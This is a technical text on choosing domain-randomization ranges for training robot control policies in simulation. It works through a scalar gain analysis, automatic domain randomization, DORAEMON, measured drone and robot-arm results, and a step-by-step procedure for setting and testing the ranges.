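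## Choosing how wide to make the training range

The simplest remedy for a failure outside the training range is to widen the range. If the walking robot falls with a 4 kg payload after training on 0 to 3 kg, the team can retrain it on 0 to 5 kg, so that handling 4 kg becomes interpolation. But one policy then has to control a wider variety of robots, and an action that suits the heaviest may not suit the lightest. The scalar system shows how this conflict worsens as the range widens, and at what width a single policy stops working.

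### How far a single gain can stretch

Suppose the error grows by a factor *a* per step when the policy does nothing, so that x' = ax + bu with *a* above 1. The earlier example had a = 1.2. A policy u = −kx multiplies the error by a − bk at each step, and the error dies out if this factor lies between −1 and 1. The gain k must therefore satisfy

$$\frac{a-1}{b} < k < \frac{a+1}{b}$$

Weak motors need a high gain to stop the error from growing, and strong motors need a low one to avoid overcorrecting. A gain that works for every b from b_min to b_max has to be above (a − 1)/b_min and below (a + 1)/b_max. Such a gain exists only if

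$$\frac{b_{\max}}{b_{\min}} < \frac{a+1}{a-1}$$

For a = 1.2, the limit on the ratio is 11. For a = 2, meaning the robot's error doubles at every step, the limit is 3. Acting more often raises the limit. If this robot's controller acts twice as often, the error grows by a factor of √2 per step instead of 2, and the limit becomes about 5.8.

Performance suffers well before the limit. The gain with the best worst case is k = 2a/(b_min + b_max), which makes performance equally bad at both ends of the range. If r is the ratio b_max/b_min, the size of the error at either end is multiplied by a(r − 1)/(r + 1) at each step. The table gives this factor for a = 1.2.

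| Ratio of strongest to weakest motors | Factor per step at the ends | Steps until the error is below a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (0.8 to 1.2) | 0.24 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 11 |
| 9 | 0.96 | 57 |
| 11 | 1.00 | Never |

A wide training range can also worsen performance in the middle of the range. Suppose nobody has measured the motors, so the team trains for strengths from a third of normal to three times normal. The gain with the best worst-case performance is then 0.72. If the real motors have normal strength (b = 1), this policy takes four steps to bring an error below a tenth of its original size, while a policy tuned to b = 1 takes one.

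When the training range is wider than the limit, a policy trained for average success fails on part of the range. With a = 2 and motor strength b drawn uniformly from 0.5 to 4, a gain of 0.75 works for every b between 1.33 and 4. That is 76% of the range, the most any gain can cover. But this policy fails at b = 1, where a policy trained on 0.8 to 1.2 would have worked easily.

The team could instead split the range and train one policy for 0.5 to 1.4 and another for 1.4 to 4. Each part has a ratio below 3, but someone has to know which policy to load. Otherwise, the team could train an adaptive policy that estimates b as it runs. The limits of 11 and 3 are for a single gain, so they don't apply directly to a walking policy. But a walking policy can make a similar compromise, as the TRON 1 policy did when it walked on its knees.

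### Ranges set by hand

Many teams choose ranges by judgment. *ODYSSEY* (2025), a study of a four-legged robot with an arm, varied friction from 0.4 to 2.0, changed the body's mass by up to 5 kg either way, and multiplied the motor gains by 0.8 to 1.2. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used broad, plausible ranges for a robot arm without tuning them extensively, and left open whether narrower or wider ranges would be better.

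Engineers usually improve such choices by trial and error. *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021) explains that they don't know in advance which setting will work best, so they adjust it according to how the real robot performs. Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, showed that the choice strongly affects real performance and that a program can make the adjustments. Their search used the cross-entropy method, as *Sim-to-Real Transfer with Incremental Environment Complexity for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes. The program samples several candidate distributions, trains a policy on each, scores the policies in the real environment, and samples the next candidates near the best ones. This optimizes real performance, which is the goal, but every candidate requires a training run and a set of real trials,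 some of them with bad policies.

### Automatic domain randomization

An OpenAI team found a way to widen the ranges without real trials. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, called it automatic domain randomization. Training starts with every factor fixed at a value calibrated on the real robot, so every range has zero width. The program then repeats these steps:

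1. It picks one factor at random and fixes it at its current lower or upper limit.
2. It draws all the other factors from their current ranges, runs the policy and stores the score with the others for that limit.
3. Once that limit has enough scores, the program averages them and clears the list.
4. If the average is above a high threshold, the limit moves outward by a fixed step. If it is below a low threshold, the limit moves inward. Otherwise it stays.

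Between these tests, ordinary training episodes draw every factor from the current ranges. Akkaya and colleagues measured the overall width by the entropy per factor,

$$H = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log(\text{upper limit}_i-\text{lower limit}_i)$$

where d is the number of factors. Raising e to the power H gives the geometric mean of the widths, so an increase of 0.1 in H means ranges about 10% wider on average. The average can hide a lot, since doubling one range and halving another leaves H unchanged.

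In the simpler task, a robot hand turned a block to one target orientation after another, up to 50 in a row. The table gives the mean number of successes over 500 simulated and 10 real trials, with the standard error for the real ones. The simulated trials used the hand-tuned ranges.

| Training | Time | Entropy | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned ranges | 13.8 days | −0.348 or less | 42.5 | 2.7 ± 1.1 |
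| Automatic, small | 0.6 days | −0.881 | 21.0 | 1.4 ± 0.9 |
| Automatic, medium | 4.4 days | −0.135 | 34.4 | 3.2 ± 1.2 |
| Automatic, large | 13.8 days | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 ± 3.6 |
| Automatic, largest | Much longer, at larger scale | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 ± 6.4 |

The fair comparison is between the policy trained on hand-tuned ranges and "large", which was trained on automatic ranges for the same time and with the same settings. The automatic ranges were at least 60% wider on average. The two policies did almost equally well in simulation, but "large" did about five times as well on the real hand. The gap on the real hand is 2.8 standard errors, but it could partly reflect a lucky training run because there was only one policy of each kind.

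The other rows show less about width, because the policies with wider ranges had also trained for longer. The "medium" ranges were already wider than the hand-tuned ones, but the policy trained on them for a third as long did no better on the real hand than the hand-tuned policy. On the Rubik's cube, the two longest-trained policies averaged 17.8 and 26.8 successful moves, with entropies of 0.467 and 0.479. Their ranges differed by about 1%, so if the improvement is more than noise, it came from something other than width.

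Manually tuned ranges also go out of date. A policy from the team's previous study averaged 18.8 successes in that study, but 4.0 when they ran it again after changing the robot hand and its surroundings.

Akkaya and colleagues wanted wide ranges both to cover the real hand and to make the policy adapt. They hypothesized that a policy with memory can't memorize a solution for every condition in a wide range, so it has to learn to infer the physics as it goes. By the end of training on the block task, the block's mass varied from 23 to 179 grams and gravity from 6 to 14 m/s², a spread found in no laboratory. In simulation, the Rubik's cube policy took about 5.6 seconds for its first flip of the cube and about 4 seconds for later ones. When they erased its memory partway through, flips slowed down and then sped up again. The policy was therefore adapting, as the scalar system suggests it must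 once the range is wide enough.

Widening the ranges gradually also made training faster. Policies trained from scratch on fixed small, medium, large or extra-large ranges all took longer to reach good simulated performance than one whose ranges grew during training, and training took longer as the fixed ranges got wider.

### Corners never get their own test

Automatic domain randomization moves each limit according to performance averaged over all the other factors, so failure at a combination of two limits can go unnoticed. Suppose the walking robot's ranges have grown to payloads of 0 to 3 kg and friction of 0.4 to 1.2, and it falls whenever the payload is above 2.5 kg and friction is below 0.5. With the payload fixed at 3 kg, an eighth of the friction draws are below 0.5, so it succeeds 87.5% of the time. With friction fixed at 0.4, a sixth of the payload draws are above 2.5 kg, so it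 succeeds 83% of the time. If the threshold for widening is 80%, both limits move outward, even though the robot always falls with a 3 kg payload and friction of 0.4.

A team could add a step that fixes two factors at their limits. Seventeen factors have 34 single limits and 544 pairs of limits from different factors, so testing every pair takes 16 times as many episodes as testing each limit alone. A team could run this check at the end of training, even if it is too slow to repeat at every step.

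### Other ways to let the program choose

Tests at the limits also use episodes inefficiently, because each one gives information about at most one limit. *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (Tiboni, Klink and colleagues, 2023) introduces DORAEMON, a method that adjusts all the factors at once. It searches for the distribution with the highest entropy under which the policy still succeeds with a chosen probability α.

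DORAEMON estimates success under a new distribution by reweighting episodes it already has. For example, a policy might succeed in 90% of 80 episodes with payloads below 2 kg and 60% of 20 episodes with heavier payloads, which is 84% overall. Under a candidate distribution that draws heavy payloads twice as often, each heavy episode counts double and each light one counts three-quarters, so the estimate falls to 78%. If the minimum success rate α is 80%, DORAEMON rejects this candidate. Each update can change the distribution only a little, and if success falls below α, DORAEMON first looks for a nearby distribution where the policy succeeds more often.

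The comparison included automatic domain randomization and LSDR, a method from *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* (2019). LSDR starts with ranges guessed by an engineer and learns which distribution to train on so that the policy does well across those ranges. A robot arm had to push a box to within 3 cm of a target, with 17 randomized factors, including the box's mass and center of mass.

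| Training | Success in simulation, full ranges | Success on the real arm, 30 trials |
|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 15% | 13% |
| Full ranges from the start | 0.02% | 0% |
| Automatic domain randomization | 30% | 27% |
| LSDR | 38% | 47% |
| DORAEMON | 67% | 60% |

Ten policies trained on the full ranges from the start learned nothing useful. DORAEMON's policies succeeded in two-thirds of simulated episodes drawn from the same ranges, so the ranges were not impossible. This differs from the limit on the ratio of b, where no amount of training would help. On the real arm, DORAEMON's lead over automatic domain randomization is 2.8 standard errors if the trials were independent, but its lead over LSDR is only about one standard error.

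*Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids the same training failure with a simpler rule. Once the policy reaches a set success rate, all the ranges start widening toward preset limits on a fixed schedule.

The range that DORAEMON ends with can be much wider than the range in which its policy works. Tiboni and colleagues illustrate this with a cart balancing on a slope of random steepness. If the cart's maximum force is half its weight, no policy can hold it on a slope steeper than 30 degrees. With α at 50%, a perfect policy could still keep a uniform training range of 60 degrees in either direction, even though half of that range is impossible. The researchers used 50% in all their experiments because it gave better results over the full ranges than stricter values. A tester therefore learns very little from the final logged ranges about where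 the policy succeeds. Corners also remain a weak point, because failures there lower the overall success rate only slightly.

*Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) leaves the engineer to set the ranges, but trains more often on the most informative conditions within them. It attributes some unreliable policies to uniform sampling. *Generating Automatic Curricula via Self-Supervised Active Domain Randomization* (2020) explains how the method finds informative conditions. One network learns to distinguish the robot's motion under reference physics from its motion under randomized physics, and the sampler is rewarded for proposing conditions where the difference is easy to detect. This puts more training where physics changes the robot's behavior most, but those conditions may include some that no real robot will meet.

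All of these methods except Vuong and colleagues' search widen or reshape the ranges without using data from the real robot. Danesh and colleagues used recordings from the real robot to decide when to stop widening the range. They trained several networks to predict the policy's return, with similar predictions on data from the current range and different predictions on data from a slightly wider one. If the predictions also differ on the real recordings, the real robot probably lies outside the current range, so they widen the range and continue training.

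Danesh and colleagues tried this on ANYmal, a four-legged robot, with ten recorded runs of an existing safe controller. With added masses of −1 to 1 kg in training, the networks' outputs on the recordings differed too much. With −3 to 3 kg the outputs were close enough, so they used that range instead of widening it to the simulator's default of −5 to 5 kg. The robot then completed all of its one-minute trials on three kinds of floor, including those with a 3 kg payload. The trials show that the chosen range was wide enough for that payload, but not whether −1 to 1 kg would have been too narrow or −5 to 5 kg would have made the robot walk worse.

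The method widens one factor at a time, so it has the same problem with corners. It also depends on recordings that represent the robot's future use, so ten runs on dry concrete would not be enough for a robot that will also be used on wet tiles.

### What excess width cost a small drone

Gräfe, Scherer and colleagues (2026) give the clearest recent measurement of this drawback in *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless*. They measured the motors of the Crazyflie Brushless, a drone that weighs about 40 grams, and fitted the remaining parameters to recorded flights. They then trained policies with four amounts of randomization. At magnitude 1.0, they varied mass by ±10%, inertia, motor response and thrust by ±20%, and the center of gravity by ±1 cm. They also tilted the attitude measurements by up to 15 degrees. The other magnitudes scale all these ranges together. In the hover test, the real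 drone had to stay at one point for a few seconds.

| Magnitude | Mass range | Thrust range | Mean distance from target | Variation in motor commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | 285 mm | 0.020 |
| 0.5 | ±5% | ±10% | 100 mm | 0.025 |
| 1.0 | ±10% | ±20% | 43 mm | 0.020 |
| 1.5 | ±15% | ±30% | 71 mm | 0.055 |

The drone's standard controller, which doesn't use learning, stayed within 28 mm on average. Raising the randomization magnitude from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the trained controller's error by two-thirds and nearly tripled the variation in its motor commands. Gräfe and colleagues recommend ranges of ±10% to ±20% for mass, inertia, motor response and thrust. They think a controller that mainly has to keep the drone level may need less randomization or none, since even the policy trained without it flew level, though it mostly missed its target height.

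The recommendation is essentially the best of four settings, so the true optimum could be anywhere between magnitudes 0.5 and 1.5. All the ranges grew together, so it is also unclear which one caused the loss of accuracy at 1.5. One possible cause is the tilt in the attitude measurements. A drone that holds its height but misjudges its tilt by 15 degrees accelerates sideways at about 2.6 m/s², or about 4.1 m/s² if the error is 22.5 degrees. Gräfe and colleagues also used the same reward for every magnitude, and retuning it might have recovered some of the accuracy.

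Even so, the pattern fits the results from the racing drones and TOCABI, where both too little and too much randomization also hurt performance. Designers therefore have to find the best width by testing the finished policy.

### Measuring the robot or injecting random forces

If the robot's parameters are uncertain mainly because nobody has measured them, measuring them often takes less effort than training a policy to cope with the uncertainty. For example, Gräfe and colleagues suspect that small errors in mass and thrust caused most of the Crazyflie's height error, and suggest correcting this one error with a constant offset to the motor commands instead of more randomization.

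Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020), in *Crossing the Gap*, describe a way to check the ranges before training. They wrote a simple fixed controller for each task and ran it several times on a real robot arm. They then ran it in simulation with new parameters each time, and adjusted the ranges until the simulated motions varied about as much as the real ones. This check can show that the ranges are too narrow or too wide overall, but different sets of parameters can produce the same motion. A narrow range around a wrong estimate is worse than a wide one, as with the TRON 1 policy that trained on a friction estimate far above the real value.

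Valassakis and colleagues also tested a much simpler method, *random force injection*, which keeps the simulated physics fixed and adds a random force to every joint and object at each time step. The forces average zero, so an engineer only has to choose their maximum size. The method had 7 to 13 settings per task, compared with 31 to 67 for domain randomization, and tuning took hours instead of days. The table compares fixed policies on the real arm, with 21 trials each for reaching and pushing and 7 for sliding.

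| Task | No randomization | Domain randomization | Random forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 19% | 62% | 86% |
| Push a puck | 19% | 33% | 81% |
| Slide an object on a tilting plate | 0% | 0% | 14% |

The advantage in pushing is about 3.6 standard errors, the one in reaching is weaker, and a single success in sliding is little evidence. In sliding, the object also fell off the plate in four of seven trials with random forces, but never with domain randomization. Valassakis and colleagues conclude only that random forces did no worse when time for tuning is limited. They allowed at most two rounds of adjustment after training, so better-tuned ranges might have changed the result.

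These trials tested transfer to one real arm under ordinary conditions, not with a heavier load or weaker motors. In the scalar system, random forces would not have helped with changes in motor strength. With an independent random push added at each step, the gain that minimizes the average squared error at b = 1 is still 1.2, however strong the pushes are, so the policy still fails at b = 1.833. On a walking robot, random forces can help indirectly, because they push it into postures it has to recover from. But forces that average zero don't prepare a policy for a payload, which pulls the robot down at every step.

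Cha and colleagues' mixed results with random forces on TOCABI fit this account. Random forces are a good first baseline for a team with little time to tune. The team can also randomize a few factors known to vary widely, such as payload.

### A procedure for setting the ranges

The first step is to measure separately how uncertain the team is about the robot itself and how much conditions will vary in use. For the walking robot, the team weighs the body and the loads, drags a foot across each kind of floor to measure friction, and records how the motors respond with a full and a nearly empty battery. They repeat each measurement to see how reliable it is.

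The range for each factor should include every value expected in use, plus measurement error and a margin. If the heaviest planned load is 2.5 kg, an upper limit of 3 kg leaves room for loading errors. If the most slippery floor has a friction coefficient of 0.5, give or take 0.05, a lower limit of 0.4 is reasonable. Results from both drone studies suggest a margin of roughly 10% even for carefully measured parameters, since the randomization also has to make up for effects that the simulator lacks. Before training, the team can compare real and simulated motion, as Valassakis and colleagues did. If no draw from the ranges reproduces the real motion, the simulator probably lacks an effect, and wider ranges may not make up for it.

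The team then trains one policy on these ranges and another on narrow ranges around the measured values. It tests both under ordinary conditions to see how much the extra width reduces performance. If the wide policy is clearly slower or less accurate, the team first narrows the ranges whose width was guessed, because a measurement may be able to replace the guess.

The team next tests the edges of the training ranges, one factor at a time, and the corners that look hardest. A failure inside the ranges matters more than one outside, because the team chose those ranges to include expected conditions.

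After that, a sweep locates the failure boundary. Raising the payload from 3.2 to 6 kg in steps of 0.2 kg, with 20 episodes at each value, takes 300 episodes. Repeating the sweep with low friction and weak motors shows how far the boundary moves. Where performance starts to drop, reference policies show whether the task is still possible. The choice of training range then depends on these results.

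| Finding | Choice | What would make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The boundary is far beyond any expected condition, even in the unfavorable sweep | Keep the range | An untested factor moves the boundary closer, or the team retrains and the new policy has a different boundary |
| The boundary is too close, but a reference policy succeeds there | Widen the range | The new policy does worse under ordinary conditions, or succeeds with an unacceptable gait |
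| The widened policy fails or slows down where narrow policies succeed | Use an adaptive policy, or split the range | The policy can't identify the condition in time, or someone loads the wrong policy |
| Well-tuned reference policies fail there too | Restrict the robot's use, or change the hardware | Nobody can tell during operation when the robot is outside the permitted conditions |

A team should compare an adaptive policy with a fixed one before relying on it. Valassakis and colleagues found that, in a reaching task, adaptive policies with memory succeeded in only 14% of real trials after domain randomization, compared with 62% for fixed policies. They suspect that the short episodes left too little time to infer the physics, and that more tuning might have helped.

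Restrictions are practical for some factors and not for others. An operator can weigh a load before the robot picks it up, so a 3 kg limit is easy to enforce, but few operators can measure the friction of a wet floor before the robot steps on it. If the failure boundary for friction is close to the levels the robot may encounter, the team needs a policy or a foot that copes with slippery floors, or a rule that keeps the robot off any floor that might be wet.
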